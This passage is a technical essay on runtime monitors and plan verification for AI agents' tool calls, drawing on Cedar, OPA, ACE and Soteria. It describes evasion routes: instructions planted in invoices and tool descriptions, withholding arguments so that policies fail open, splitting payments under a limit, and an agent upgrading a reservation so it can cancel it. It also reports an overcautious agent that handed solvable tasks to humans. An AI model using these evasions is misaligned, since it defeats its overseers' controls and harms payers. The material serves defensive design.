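Partial evaluation produces these answers by substitution and simplification. It is easiest to follow on the policy as a single formula. The monitor has established that nobody has approved a larger payment, so it replaces `approved` with false:

```
to ∈ Register  and  (amount ≤ 500  or  approved)     the policy
to ∈ Register  and  (amount ≤ 500  or  false)        after substitution
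to ∈ Register  and  amount ≤ 500                     because "A or false" is A
```

The last line is the residual, which requires the account to be in the register and the amount to be at most 500. Three similar rules cover the other simplifications: "A or true" is true, "A and true" is A, and "A and false" is false. If an approval is on record, the part in brackets becomes true and the residual reduces to `to ∈ Register`. If the account is outside the register, the whole formula becomes false and the monitor refuses the call whatever the amount. When the invoice comes back with 480 and NW-2201, the monitor puts both into the residual and gets true.

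The residual also shows which missing values matter, since it contains `to` and `amount` but not `memo`. If the monitor returned those two names, the agent would not have to guess which values are needed, as it would with `insufficient_evidence` alone.

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, had an earlier form of the technique. Open Policy Agent's *Partial Evaluation* presents it as a feature of version 0.6. The caller declares some inputs unknown, and OPA returns a new policy instead of a decision. For example, a rule might compute a risk score from the number of deletions and additions in a request and compare it with a limit of 100. OPA cannot compute the score without the request, so it leaves the calculation and the comparison in the new policy. To save time, OPA does the slow part once, in advance, and keeps the result for all later requests. On a policy for smart-home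 appliances with hundreds of entries, this cut the time per query from about 5 milliseconds to about 0.05.

### When "unknown" loses information

A simpler method uses the logician Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, in which a statement is true, false or unknown. This method does not produce a residual. "A and B" is false if either part is false, true if both are true, and otherwise unknown. "A or B" is true if either part is true, false if both are false, and otherwise unknown. "Not A" is unknown if A is unknown. The monitor marks each comparison that involves a missing value as unknown, then applies these rules to work out the value of the whole expression.

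Whenever this method arrives at true or false, every completion agrees. But it can also arrive at unknown when every completion agrees. Take

```
amount ≤ 500  or  amount > 500
```

This is true for every amount. In Kleene's logic, however, each half is unknown, and "unknown or unknown" is unknown. The method evaluates the halves separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that both are about the same amount.

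Separate rules can easily combine to permit every possible value of an unknown argument, even if no single rule does. Suppose one rule permits the finance department to pay up to 500, and another, written later, permits the finance director to pay sums above 500. The director is in the finance department and so may pay any amount. But if the director makes a payment of unknown size, neither "permit" rule can be resolved without the amount, and Cedar returns no decision when it combines them. A monitor's "undecided" therefore has to include calls whose outcome is already fixed but which the monitor cannot settle, as well as calls whose outcome depends on the missing value.

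Partial evaluation may not detect that the two rules together cover every case. Its advantage over Kleene's logic here is that it keeps the two comparisons for a later check to resolve, instead of returning only "unknown".

### What an exact answer costs

A solver can settle such cases. It is a program that takes a formula and searches for values that make it true, or proves that there are none. The monitor would ask it two questions about the incomplete call:

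1. Is there a completion that the policy refuses? If not, permit.
2. Is there a completion that the policy permits? If not, refuse.

If both exist, the call is undecided in the strict sense, and the solver can give an example of each. For the director's payment, the answer to the first question is no.

These answers are exact only if the translation of the policy into a formula is faithful and the solver always finishes, and neither is guaranteed. If a policy could multiply unknown whole numbers of any size, no algorithm could answer every such question. Even for policies that use only "and", "or" and "not", every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Cedar's designers restricted the language with these limits in mind. *Cedar* (2024) reports that they designed it to have a sound and complete translation into logic, and *How We Built Cedar* (2024) adds that the resulting questions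 are decidable, so a solver can in principle always answer them.

In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proves the translation correct. One of her analyses checks whether a set of policies denies every request that fits a description, in which some values can be fixed and others left open. If not, it returns a concrete request that the policies allow. On eight example applications, the queries took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and they found possible mistakes in three of the eight.

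Two questions per call would take at most about 120 milliseconds at those rates. This is much slower than an ordinary check in Yuan and colleagues' gateway, but hardly noticeable next to a model's response time. The timings are for small examples, though, and AWS runs its analyses when somebody writes or attaches a policy, not on each tool call. The solver is also a large program, and Torlak's proofs assume its answers are correct. A monitor that relied on it for permits would have trouble meeting Anderson's requirement of being small enough to verify. The monitor could use the solver for early refusals and advice, where an error would only be inconvenient, and leave permits to the ordinary evaluator.

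### Cedar's theorem

A monitor that decides on a residual needs some assurance that it has not changed the policy along the way. Cedar's developers have proved this for what they call type-aware partial evaluation (Windley, below, calls it "typed"), which uses a schema listing the types of all the values. Let P be the policies, q an incomplete request and R the residual of P on q. Then for every complete request x that fits q:

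```
1.  evaluate(R, x) = evaluate(P, x)
2.  if R already yields a decision d, then evaluate(P, x) yields d
```

The first line means that the monitor can substitute 480 and NW-2201 into the residual and get the same response as from the full policy. That response includes the rules that determined the decision and any errors, so an audit log of the later check would list the same rules. The second line means that no missing value can overturn an early decision. But the monitor may not reach an early decision even when every possible set of missing values would lead to the same one, as with the finance director's payment.

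In the formal statement, q and x also include the data that the policies refer to, such as the members of the register. The theorem has further assumptions:

- The complete request and data must be valid under the schema, and they must agree with everything that was already known at the first evaluation.
- Partial evaluation must have succeeded. For this, Cedar's code requires that the policies pass validation against the schema and that they be static, without the blanks that Cedar's policy templates have.
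- The proof is about a model of Cedar in Lean, while the production code is in Rust. As Torlak describes, the developers compare the two on large numbers of random inputs, which is good evidence but not proof.

The Rust code checks the first assumption itself. Before evaluating a residual on a complete request, it checks that the request and data are valid and consistent with the earlier values, and it returns an error if they aren't.

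The feature is limited for tool calls because Cedar's interface requires the context of a request to be either fully known or fully unknown, and AWS's gateway puts all the arguments of a call into the context. Suppose the agent has an account number outside the register while the amount is still pending. This case is a firm refusal in the table above. But a monitor that follows the gateway's format would have to declare the whole context unknown because of the amount, so it couldn't use the account number and would return "undecided".

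A developer can work around this by leaving the memo out of the request, since no rule refers to it. The developer can also make the account the resource of the request, because Cedar accepts an unknown resource alongside a known context and vice versa. Such fixes require designing the request around the values that tend to be missing, which is feasible for one payment tool but tedious for hundreds of tools.

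The feature is also still experimental in Cedar 4.11.1, with a warning that any release may break it. Cedar recommends it over an older experimental version of partial evaluation. According to *Partial Evaluation Cedar Meeting*, some customers try partial evaluation, find it "too raw" and give up. The notes are undated, so the complaint may be about the older version.

### Values that are absent, not unknown

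The theorem guarantees the same answer as the full policy, but the full policy may itself mishandle a missing value. Suppose the company's tool also takes a currency, and the company adds a rule:

```
forbid pay   when  currency ≠ "EUR"
```

A payment of 480 dollars to Northwind makes the rule true, so the monitor refuses the payment. If the agent sends the same payment without a currency, the rule's currency comparison raises an error. Cedar skips rules that raise errors, and the "permit" rule is still true, so the payment goes through. If the tool then takes the currency from the invoice, the company has paid in dollars. Access control researchers use the term attribute hiding for withholding a value to turn a refusal into a permit. This violates VeriWeave Govern's principle of evidence monotonicity.

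Cedar's documentation explains why it skips policies that raise errors. If any error led to a refusal, an application that worked well with 100 policies might start refusing everything because the 101st had a mistake. The response lists the errors, so an application can choose to refuse when it finds one. Cedar's developers also recognized that skipping can be dangerous. In a proposal about spaces in names, they rejected one option because existing "forbid" rules might then raise errors and be skipped, and the system "could fail open".

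Cerbos, a competing policy engine, recently moved the other way by adding a strict mode, released in August 2026. Olivier (2026) explains in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0* that a condition with an unknown field used to count as unsatisfied, so the rule did not match. Strict mode turns such errors into denials. This seems the better choice for tool calls, since the model writes the arguments and can leave one out by mistake or on an attacker's instructions.

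Validation against a schema removes the error but not necessarily the hole. According to *How We Built Cedar*, policies that pass validation never raise type errors on requests that fit the schema. If the currency is optional, the author therefore has to test for its presence before comparing it, and there are two ways to write the test:

```
forbid pay   when    currency is present and currency ≠ "EUR"
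forbid pay   unless  currency is present and currency = "EUR"
```

Both pass validation, but the first still allows a payment without a currency, while the second refuses it. Torlak's running example, a platform for online courses, has a rule of the safe kind. It forbids premium courses to any user whose record has no premium plan, so a user gains nothing by hiding the plan.

A monitor that uses partial evaluation therefore has to distinguish an absent value from one that is still unknown. If `currency` is a placeholder and the monitor declares it unknown, the "forbid" rule is open and the payment stays undecided. If the monitor drops the placeholder from the request, the first of the two rules is false and the payment passes.

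### Hiding tools that could never succeed

The most prominent use of partial evaluation for agents is the tool list of AWS's AgentCore gateway, which leaves out tools that its policies would always refuse. In an example from AWS, one policy permits a bulk discount if the customer tier in the user's token is "Platinum" and the order is for at least 50 items, with no limited-edition or seasonal products. When the gateway lists the tools, it has the token but no order. For a gold customer, the first condition is false, so the gateway leaves out the discount tool unless another policy permits it. For a platinum customer, the conditions on quantity and products are still undecided, so the gateway lists the tool.

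The method is imprecise here too. In another of AWS's examples, one rule permits gold customers refunds below 100, and another forbids gold and platinum customers refunds below 500. No gold customer can get a refund under these two rules. But neither rule can be decided while the amount is unknown, so Cedar's table gives an undecided outcome, and the agent would see a refund tool that always fails. AWS uses a solver to catch this conflict when somebody attaches the policies to the gateway. If the conflict went undetected, the harm would be a few pointless calls.

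Hiding tools prevents no harmful action that the ordinary check would have let through, because the gateway would have refused calls to the hidden tools at dispatch. AWS therefore overstates the benefit when it writes that hiding tools eliminates "an entire class of risk". Hiding tools does reduce failed attempts and save room in the model's context, but Northwind gets neither benefit because `pay` stays on the list.

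### Giving the residual to the agent

Phil Windley, who writes about digital identity, goes further in *Beyond Denial* by giving the agent the condition itself. His demonstration uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with Cedar as the policy engine. The agent has to create a file containing "Hello World!". The policy permits writing under `/tmp/` and `/var/tmp/` and forbids it in protected directories such as `/etc/`.

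In the basic version, the agent proposes `/etc/demo-test.txt`, Cedar refuses, and the agent tries again under `/tmp/`. In the extended version, OpenClaw first queries Cedar with the agent's identity and the action "write file" but no path. Cedar returns the condition that the path must meet, and OpenClaw adds it to the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model). The agent then proposes `/tmp/hello.txt`, and the write succeeds on the first attempt. Cedar checks the concrete path in both versions, so it would still refuse a forbidden path if the model ignored the condition.

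Windley says the change is measurable but gives no measurements beyond this one scenario. An agent given the condition plausibly makes fewer forbidden requests. How many fewer would depend on how well the model follows the condition and whether it would have picked a forbidden path without it.

In Northwind's case, the prompt would tell the agent that payments need an account in the register and a total of at most 500 unless somebody has approved them. An agent that found an invoice for 900 could then ask for approval before trying to pay. But because it knows the limit, it could also send two payments of 450, each of which satisfies the policy. An instruction planted in an invoice could use the same information.

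The main objection to sharing residuals is that they reveal the policy. They can also reveal data, because partial evaluation replaces names with what they stand for. If the policy includes the register as a list of accounts, as AWS's rules require, the residual contains every supplier's account number.

The value of secrecy here depends on the rule. An agent can find a limit of 500 from a handful of refused calls, so hiding it gives little protection. The proper defence against split payments is a cap on the total per supplier. Hiding the list of accounts is more useful because an agent could not guess it. A company could reasonably give the agent the limit, keep the list inside the monitor, and tell the agent only that the account must be registered.

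### Conditions for somebody else to check

So far, the monitor that derives the condition has also made the final check, but it can instead pass the condition to another system. Windley's *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) describes this for systems that look up documents and put them into a model's prompt. Cedar evaluates the policy for a given user with the document unknown, and the application translates the residual into a database filter. The search then runs only over documents that the user may see. For Northwind's agent, `get_invoice` could work this way, so that invoices from other departments never reach the model.

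This approach predates AI agents. Open Policy Agent's *Write Policy in OPA. Enforce Policy in SQL* describes how to translate the remaining condition into a database query, using a chain of veterinary clinics as its example, and Olivier (2025) does the same for Cerbos in *Filtering database results with Cerbos query plans*. The translation works well because databases are built to apply a condition to many records at once. However, every property in the policy must be stored with the records, and *Partial Evaluation Cedar Meeting* warns that filtering on a field without an index makes the search slow.

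The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, is meant for purchases by agents, including those made when the user is not present. In that case, the user signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and a time. When the agent finds something that fits, it produces a "cart mandate" with the actual items and price. The intent mandate serves as a residual because it sets a condition on an amount and a seller that nobody knew when the user signed, for a later check against the actual purchase.

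This also avoids the clerk's difficulty with approvals, since a signature on "at most 500, to a registered account, before Friday" covers a definite set of payments. The signature shows who agreed to the condition and that nobody has altered it since. As with the clerk's approvals, the system that checks the mandate still has to prevent it from being used twice. The signature helps only as far as the condition is precise. A machine can compare 480 with 500, but if the user has signed for "a reasonable price", somebody has to judge what is reasonable.

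### Residuals that go out of date

A stored condition can become wrong before the missing argument arrives. Suppose that at 9:00 the agent has the account number NW-2201 but not the total. The monitor finds the account in the register and reduces the policy to `amount ≤ 500`. At 9:05 the company removes Northwind from the register for suspected fraud. When the total of 480 arrives at 9:10, the stored condition allows a payment that the full policy now forbids.

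This doesn't contradict Cedar's theorem, which assumes that known facts don't change. Cedar's re-evaluation function would detect the change and return an error if the application gave it the current register. It would not detect a change in the policies, because it uses only the residuals of the old ones. An outdated residual can also block a payment that should be allowed. If the clerk's manager approves a payment of 700 at five past nine, a residual from nine o'clock still blocks it, because that residual no longer contains `approved`.

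One remedy is to treat everything that might change as unknown. The residual then keeps `to ∈ Register` even when the account is already known, and the later check uses the current register. This allows fewer early decisions, since the monitor could no longer refuse an unregistered account immediately. OPA instead discards its stored results whenever the policy or the data changes.

The simplest remedy is to evaluate the full policy again at dispatch, as Windley's demonstration does. An ordinary evaluation takes milliseconds, so reusing the residual saves very little time. The monitor can still use the residual to refuse calls early and to advise the agent. In those uses, an outdated residual can lead to a wasted call or a wrongful refusal, which the agent can appeal by asking again. The final decision has to depend on the residual only where the later check happens without the policy, as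 in a database or at a merchant. In those cases, the residual should have an expiry time, and a short one if the underlying facts change often.

### Residuals that grow

Northwind's residual is shorter than the policy it came from, but not all residuals are. A residual's size depends a good deal on the form the engine returns. Cedar returns one residual for each original rule, under the same identifier, so the number of rules cannot grow.

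OPA writes out the combinations instead. In its benchmark, a policy grants permissions by role, and partial evaluation turns the roles and their assignments into a flat list of rules. With 2,000 roles and 2,000 assignments, a query then takes 0.06 milliseconds instead of 45. But producing the list takes 32 seconds, compared with 8 seconds for half as many, so doubling the data roughly quadruples the time. OPA recommends doing this outside the path of live requests. That is acceptable for a policy that changes once a day, but too slow for a residual that the monitor must compute anew for every tool call.

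Exceptions are worse. Suppose a company refuses a payment if the supplier is new and the amount is above 100, or if the supplier is foreign and the tax number is missing. To state what it permits as a list of alternatives, one has to negate one condition from each exception, which gives four combinations:

```
not ((a and b) or (c and d))
   =  (not a and not c) or (not a and not d)
      or (not b and not c) or (not b and not d)
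```

Expanding the negations of n exceptions with two conditions each gives 2ⁿ combinations, so ten exceptions give 1,024. Open Policy Agent expands negations this way because the result is easier to translate into database languages, but it caps the expansion because the number of combinations can get large.

A database can process a long filter, but a language model or a clerk can't do much with a thousand alternatives. The unexpanded form, which keeps the two exceptions in the order they were written, is better for them. If a company has hundreds of rules, even that form may be too long to read. The monitor could then return to the agent only a list of the missing arguments, or use a solver to find one concrete payment the policy would permit and one it would refuse.

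## Verifying a whole plan before its values exist

A residual concerns a single call. If Northwind's invoice comes to 900, the monitor refuses the payment and the agent has to find another way to proceed. A plan can cover this case in advance, for example "pay when the total is at most 500, otherwise ask for approval first". The payment will then respect the limit whatever the invoice contains, and a program can prove this before `get_invoice` has run.

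To make such a proof possible, the agent has to write its plan as a small program with a name for each result. Checking the whole plan has the greatest advantage over checking calls one by one when the early calls are hard to undo. Suppose the agent marks the invoice as paid in the company's books and then tries to pay it. The monitor permits the first call, which breaks no rule, but refuses the second, leaving the books wrong and Northwind unpaid. A check of the whole plan would have found the problem before any call ran.

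### Submitting the workflow first

In *Guardians of the Agents*, Meijer proposes that the model generate a workflow and a checker verify it before the system executes it. The workflow is structured data in which each step specifies a tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the name of the next step. For the request "fetch and summarize my emails", the first step fetches the mail and names the result `emails_fetched`, the second passes that name to a summarizer, and the third returns the summary.

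The model writes all of these calls before any email arrives, so an instruction planted in an email cannot add a call. Meijer compares this to the standard defence against SQL injection, where a database keeps commands separate from user input. A malicious email can still distort the summary, because a language model writes it, so Meijer relies on conventional guardrails for the summary tool.

The workflow itself may also be unsafe. For example, a tool's description might contain a planted instruction to send a copy of every summary to an outside address, and the model might add that step. Meijer's sample rule against this has a source (the result of fetching email), a sink (the body of an outgoing email) and a condition (the recipient is outside the company's domain). The checker rejects any workflow in which data can get from the source to the sink under that condition. Existing tools that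 search program code for security bugs, such as CodeQL and Semgrep, can look for such a path without any real emails. If the recipient is the result of an earlier step, the checker can't evaluate the condition and should assume that the address is external.

Rules about what a workflow should achieve are harder to write. In Meijer's example, the user asks the agent to delete `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`, and the model writes a single call that deletes `*.txt`, because that makes a shorter workflow. If the task says only that the two files must be gone at the end, this workflow is correct. Meijer's remedy is a frame condition, a statement of what must stay the same:

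```
delete_file(pattern) guarantees:
    every file that matches the pattern is gone
    every other file is unchanged
```

Meijer attaches the frame condition to the tool and writes that the `*.txt` version then fails. The tool's frame condition alone is not enough, because the `*.txt` version still deletes the two files and so satisfies the task. The task also needs a frame condition stating that every file except `foo.txt` and `bar.txt` is unchanged. With both conditions, the checker can reject `*.txt` and accept two separate deletions. Similarly, "Northwind's September invoice is paid" is also true after a plan that pays every open invoice, so the task has to add that the agent makes no other payment.

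Meijer concedes that some checks have to stay at runtime. Java and .NET verify a program's types before it runs, but they check every array index when the program uses it, because the index has no value until then. He expects the same combination for agents. He also acknowledges that nobody had formally measured how an agent's success changes when it writes a workflow instead of calling tools directly.

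### Planning without seeing the tools

In Meijer's scheme, the planner reads the tool descriptions, and the checker has to catch any damage they cause. In *ACE*, Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025) instead keep the descriptions away from the planner. They assume any installed app, including its description, may be malicious. In one of their attacks on an earlier system, a taxi-fare app's description contained an instruction to leave a rival app out of the plan, and the planner followed it.

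ACE's planner gets only the user's request. It invents the tools it needs, such as a document loader and a summarizer, and writes an abstract plan that calls them in a restricted form of Python. A second stage matches each invented tool to an installed app to produce a concrete plan. It judges each tool-app pair separately, so one app's description can't affect the choice of another.

ACE then checks how information flows through the concrete plan. Data and apps carry labels such as "personal" and "financial", and an app may receive only data whose labels it is cleared for. A plan that loads bank details and emails them fails this check if the email app is cleared only for personal data. When the plan combines two pieces of data, the result gets a label that covers both.

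Loops need extra care because one pass can affect the next. Li and colleagues give the example of a loop that sends a variable over the network and then fills it with bank details. The first pass is harmless, but the second sends the bank details. ACE repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing, so it finds the leak without running the plan.

In tests on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases in which an app returns a planted instruction to call another app, ACE never called the attacker's app. This follows from its design, because ACE never puts an app's output into a language model's prompt. The design also made ACE less useful for ordinary tasks. With the best pair of models, ACE selected and ran the right app in 75.2% of cases, and most failures occurred when it matched the invented tools to real ones.

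The benchmark counts an attack as successful only if it triggers a new call. An attacker who changes the account number on Northwind's invoice needs no new call, since the plan already contains the payment. ACE's labels control who may receive data, but they don't check whether the account number is right. They also depend on the user to label every source of information. If the user forgets to label the bank details, the check misses the leak.

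### Proving a condition for every possible value

Northwind's policy is about amounts and accounts, so the checker has to reason about values as well as flows. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, built a system that does this. It starts from tool contracts. Each contract has a precondition, which must hold before the tool runs, and a postcondition, which the tool guarantees afterwards. For the invoice, with two extra tools for looking up the register and requesting approval, the contracts might be:

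```
get_invoice(supplier, month) → inv
    guarantees   inv.total > 0
in_register(account) → reg
    guarantees   reg is true exactly if account ∈ Register
ask_approval(account, total) → ok
    guarantees   if ok is true, then approved
pay(to, amount, memo)
    requires     to ∈ Register  and  (amount ≤ 500  or  approved)
```

Soteria represents a plan as a guarded transition system, a graph of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, a condition that must be true for the plan to take that transition. The plan ends in an accepting state if it has completed the task, or in a halting state if it can't safely continue.

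The checker goes through the graph and keeps a symbolic state at each point. This is a formula that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. It changes according to four rules:

```
after a tool call     add what the tool guarantees about its result
after a guard         add the guard's condition
where paths meet      join their formulas with "or"
before a tool call    the formula must imply what the tool requires
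```

The last rule is the actual test. Write Σ(s) for the symbolic state at s, g for the guard on the transition and P for the tool's precondition. The checker then has to prove

```
Σ(s)  and  g   ⇒   P(arguments)
```

for all values of the variables. Soteria passes this to Dafny, an automated program verifier.

The agent's original plan fails the test. After `get_invoice`, the symbolic state contains only `inv.total > 0`, which doesn't imply that the total is at most 500, that someone has approved the payment, or that the account is in the register. For example, an unapproved total of 4800 satisfies the formula but breaks the precondition. The real total of 480 is within the limit, but the checker doesn't have it, so it rejects the plan and returns the failed condition to the planner.

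The planner can repair the plan by adding branches:

```
LOOKUP     inv = get_invoice("Northwind", "2026-09")    → REGISTER
REGISTER   reg = in_register(inv.account)               → CHECK
CHECK      if not reg                                   → STOP
           if reg and inv.total ≤ 500                   → PAY
           if reg and inv.total > 500                   → ASK
ASK        ok = ask_approval(inv.account, inv.total)    → DECIDE
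DECIDE     if ok                                        → PAY
           if not ok                                    → STOP
PAY        pay(inv.account, inv.total, memo)            → DONE
```

Two paths lead to `PAY`. On the path from `CHECK`, the account is in the register and the total is at most 500. On the path from `DECIDE`, the account is in the register, the total is above 500 and somebody has approved the payment. Where they meet, the symbolic state is

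```
inv.total > 0  and  inv.account ∈ Register
and  (inv.total ≤ 500  or  (inv.total > 500  and  approved))
```

This implies everything `pay` requires, for any invoice. When the total comes back as 480, the plan goes straight to the payment. A total of 900 would have triggered an approval request. The branch at `CHECK` contains the same conditions as the residual, but the plan also specifies what to do if they fail.

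Soteria also checks that the plan can't get stuck. At `CHECK`, one of the three guards must be true for every possible invoice, which depends on every total being either at most 500 or above 500. Kleene's logic returned "unknown" for that statement, but Dafny can prove it. A second test looks for states that no run could reach, such as a branch for totals above 900 inside the branch for totals up to 500. Unreachable states usually mean the planner has made a mistake.

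The memo needs different treatment because the model writes it only while the plan runs. Soteria has an action that asks a language model for a value and states a condition the value must meet. The checker assumes the condition holds. When the text arrives, the system tests it, retries a limited number of times if it fails, and halts if it still fails. This works for a condition such as "at most 140 characters", but not for "contains nothing confidential" unless someone can turn that into a test.

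### Rules about several calls

Many policies concern the order of calls. Under one of He and colleagues' airline rules, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that none of that reservation's flights has been flown. To verify such rules in advance, the checker keeps an imaginary record of the run alongside the symbolic state. The record has a step counter, a log of calls with their arguments and results, and a provenance map that lists the tools each variable was derived from. The logged values are symbols, since no tool has run. The rules must hold for the record of every path to every end state.

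The company could use this to connect payments to invoices:

```
for every call p to pay there is an earlier call g to get_invoice with
    p.amount = g.result.total   and   p.to = g.result.account
```

A plan that hard-codes the amount 450 from the model's memory of August fails this rule because no logged invoice is guaranteed to have that total. A plan to settle an invoice of 900 with two payments of 450 also fails.

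Rules can also use the provenance map, for example to require that a refund be computed from a reservation the agent has looked up. This is weaker than equality. The map records the tool and not the individual call, so if the plan fetched both the August and the September invoice, their totals would carry the same tag. To make sure that the September total goes into the payment, the rule would also have to compare the month. (A monitor can attach such tags to real values at runtime as well.)

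Checking the whole plan is particularly useful for rules that require a later call. One benchmark in He and colleagues' evaluation requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A monitor at dispatch can refuse a write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards. A plan checker can require the second call on every path to completion. Northwind's customer might similarly require the agent to mark each invoice as paid after paying it, to prevent a second payment. The proof only covers runs that reach an end state, so it doesn't guarantee the second call if the system crashes after the first.

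Plans cannot contain cycles, so a plan cannot repeat a step until an invoice arrives. Soteria does have a separate construct for applying a call to each item in a list. Long plans are also hard for a model to get right, so Soteria provides sub-plans for standard procedures. It verifies each sub-plan once and then treats it like a tool with its own contract. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced a plan that passed verification in 65 of 68 planning attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

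### Results

If the planner still has no provable plan after eight retries, Soteria continues with the best partly verified one. Whether the plan is fully or partly verified, the agent sees it as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive, and the agent may depart from the plan. A monitor therefore checks each call at dispatch, first against the tool's precondition and then against the policy rules, using the real arguments and the record of earlier calls. These checks need no solver and take very little time. Soteria also has a strict mode, which accepts only fully verified plans and permits only the calls that the plan allows next.

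He and colleagues tested the guided version on 207 tasks: 50 in airline customer service, 114 in retail customer service and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools. They compared it with an unprotected agent, a language model that judges each call, and two runtime monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. A task counted as a success if the agent completed it without breaking any rule. The table gives the success rate of the best of these four alternatives, followed by Soteria's:

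| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Soteria's conformance, the share of tasks without a violation, was 100% throughout. The alternatives reached at most 93%.

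The customer-service tasks cost more with Soteria because it writes a new plan at every turn of the conversation. An airline task cost about 12.5 cents with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 3 to 4 cents for the alternatives, and about 80 cents with Opus, compared with 32 to 34 cents. Each Toolathlon task is a single request and needs only one plan. Soteria was cheaper on those tasks with Opus, at 43 cents compared with 90 or more.

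The largest gain, for Opus on the retail tasks, probably came more from having a plan than from proving it. The unprotected Opus agent was too cautious. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one, it looked up everything it needed to exchange an item and then transferred the customer. With a plan that specified which change to make and when, it always made the change.

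Some of the other gains are less certain. On Toolathlon, the unprotected Opus agent completed 30.2% of the tasks by the benchmark's own measure, compared with Soteria's 18.6%, and falls behind only because violations count as failures. In five repeats of the airline test with GPT-5.4-mini, using three planning retries instead of eight to save money, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

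### What 100% conformance means

He and colleagues score conformance with the same formal rules that Soteria's monitor enforces. If the monitor blocks every call that would break a rule, the score is almost bound to be 100%. Only two of the 98 rules across the three benchmarks require a later call, so the monitor can enforce nearly all of them by blocking a call at the right moment. The score confirms that the monitor works as intended, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent followed the airline's policy as a person would understand it.

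In one of the paper's examples, an unprotected agent upgraded a reservation to business class, apparently because business reservations qualify for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The paper describes the upgrade as a workaround that the policy does not permit. But the paper's formal rule accepts a cancellation if an earlier lookup showed a business-class reservation. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled would seem to satisfy all 24 airline rules.

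The authors also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to produce good rules, and a company would do the same. But it makes the test weaker than one with rules fixed in advance, because a correction can remove a violation from the count without any change in the agent's behaviour.

The comparison with AgentSpec has a related problem. It used a translation of the paper's rules into AgentSpec's format, and AgentSpec still let through 7 to 21 violations on the airline tasks. A monitor that enforced the scoring rules exactly would have let none through, so the translation must have lost something, perhaps because AgentSpec's format can't express every relation between calls. The gap in conformance therefore reflects a difference between two monitors and is not evidence for verifying plans.

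### Does an early proof add anything to a final check?

He and colleagues also ran the airline tasks with parts of Soteria switched off. They started from an unverified plan and added one part at a time:

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Verification added | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
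| Sub-plans added | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Monitor added | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Verification removed 3 violations with each model, out of 13 with one and 27 with the other, and the monitor removed the rest. Since almost all plans passed verification once sub-plans were available, most of the remaining violations probably came from the agent departing from a sound plan. Strict mode would have prevented those departures, so the proof would have applied to more of what the agent did. But strict mode refuses harmless departures too, such as looking up a second reservation that the customer has just mentioned.

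The experiment doesn't test an unverified plan with the monitor, which would be the most useful combination, so it's unclear how much of the final 60% depends on the proof. An unverified plan might help the agent just as much, as long as the monitor caught the mistakes.

Still, there is good reason to expect some benefit from verifying a whole plan, because an agent with a verified plan has a safe route to return to after a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour for agents. In one, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study.

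*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measures how often every call in a run is executable, meaning that the tool exists, the arguments fit its schema, the values from earlier calls are available and the preconditions hold. On two benchmarks with 200 tasks each, every call was executable in 47% and 48% of runs when GPT-5.4 used an unverified plan. When a second step checked the plan and sent it back for revision if necessary, the figure was 94% on both.

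Final success didn't improve in the same way. The agent with the unverified plan had the highest or joint highest success rate on both benchmarks, because it often recovered from failed calls. Unverified plans also often did worse on executability than having no plan at all, so part of the improvement from verification only undoes harm caused by planning. A language model did the check, and it checked for executability, not compliance with a policy. The results are still relevant to an agent that pays bills, because a payment made too early may be impossible to recover from, while recovering from a failed search only takes a little time.

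### When a contract is false

A proof about a plan is reliable only if the tool contracts are accurate. Suppose the contract for `get_invoice` guarantees that the account on an invoice is in the register, because the accounting system has always ensured this. The plan then doesn't need the `in_register` step, and the proof is shorter. If an update later allows invoices with accounts outside the register, the checker will still accept plans that can pay those accounts.

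Soteria's first defence is to compare each result with the tool's postcondition. If they disagree, it aborts the run, because nothing proved from that contract is reliable any more. This check can catch a bad result from `get_invoice` before the payment, but it can only check the result of `pay` after the payment has been made. Some postconditions can't be tested on the result. For example, to confirm that `delete_file` left every other file unchanged, the system would have to look at all of them.

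The monitor at dispatch is a better defence. It checks the precondition of `pay` against the real account number and total, so a false guarantee from `get_invoice` can invalidate the proof, but the payment will still be blocked. It also catches facts that change during the run, as it does for an outdated residual. The monitor needs its own access to the register to make these checks, otherwise it will repeat the mistake in the contract.

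The way people write contracts makes false ones a realistic worry. Soteria has a language model draft the contracts and rules from the policy and the tools' descriptions, and a person then corrects the drafts. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations into a formal planning language had the correct meaning. Writing the contracts and rules took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three benchmarks. A company can spend that time on its own payment tool, but hardly on each of hundreds of tools from outside suppliers, whose descriptions ACE treats as possible attacks. For those tools, it is safer to assume very little in the contract and have the plan test what it needs, as the step with `in_register` does.

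### When the plan changes

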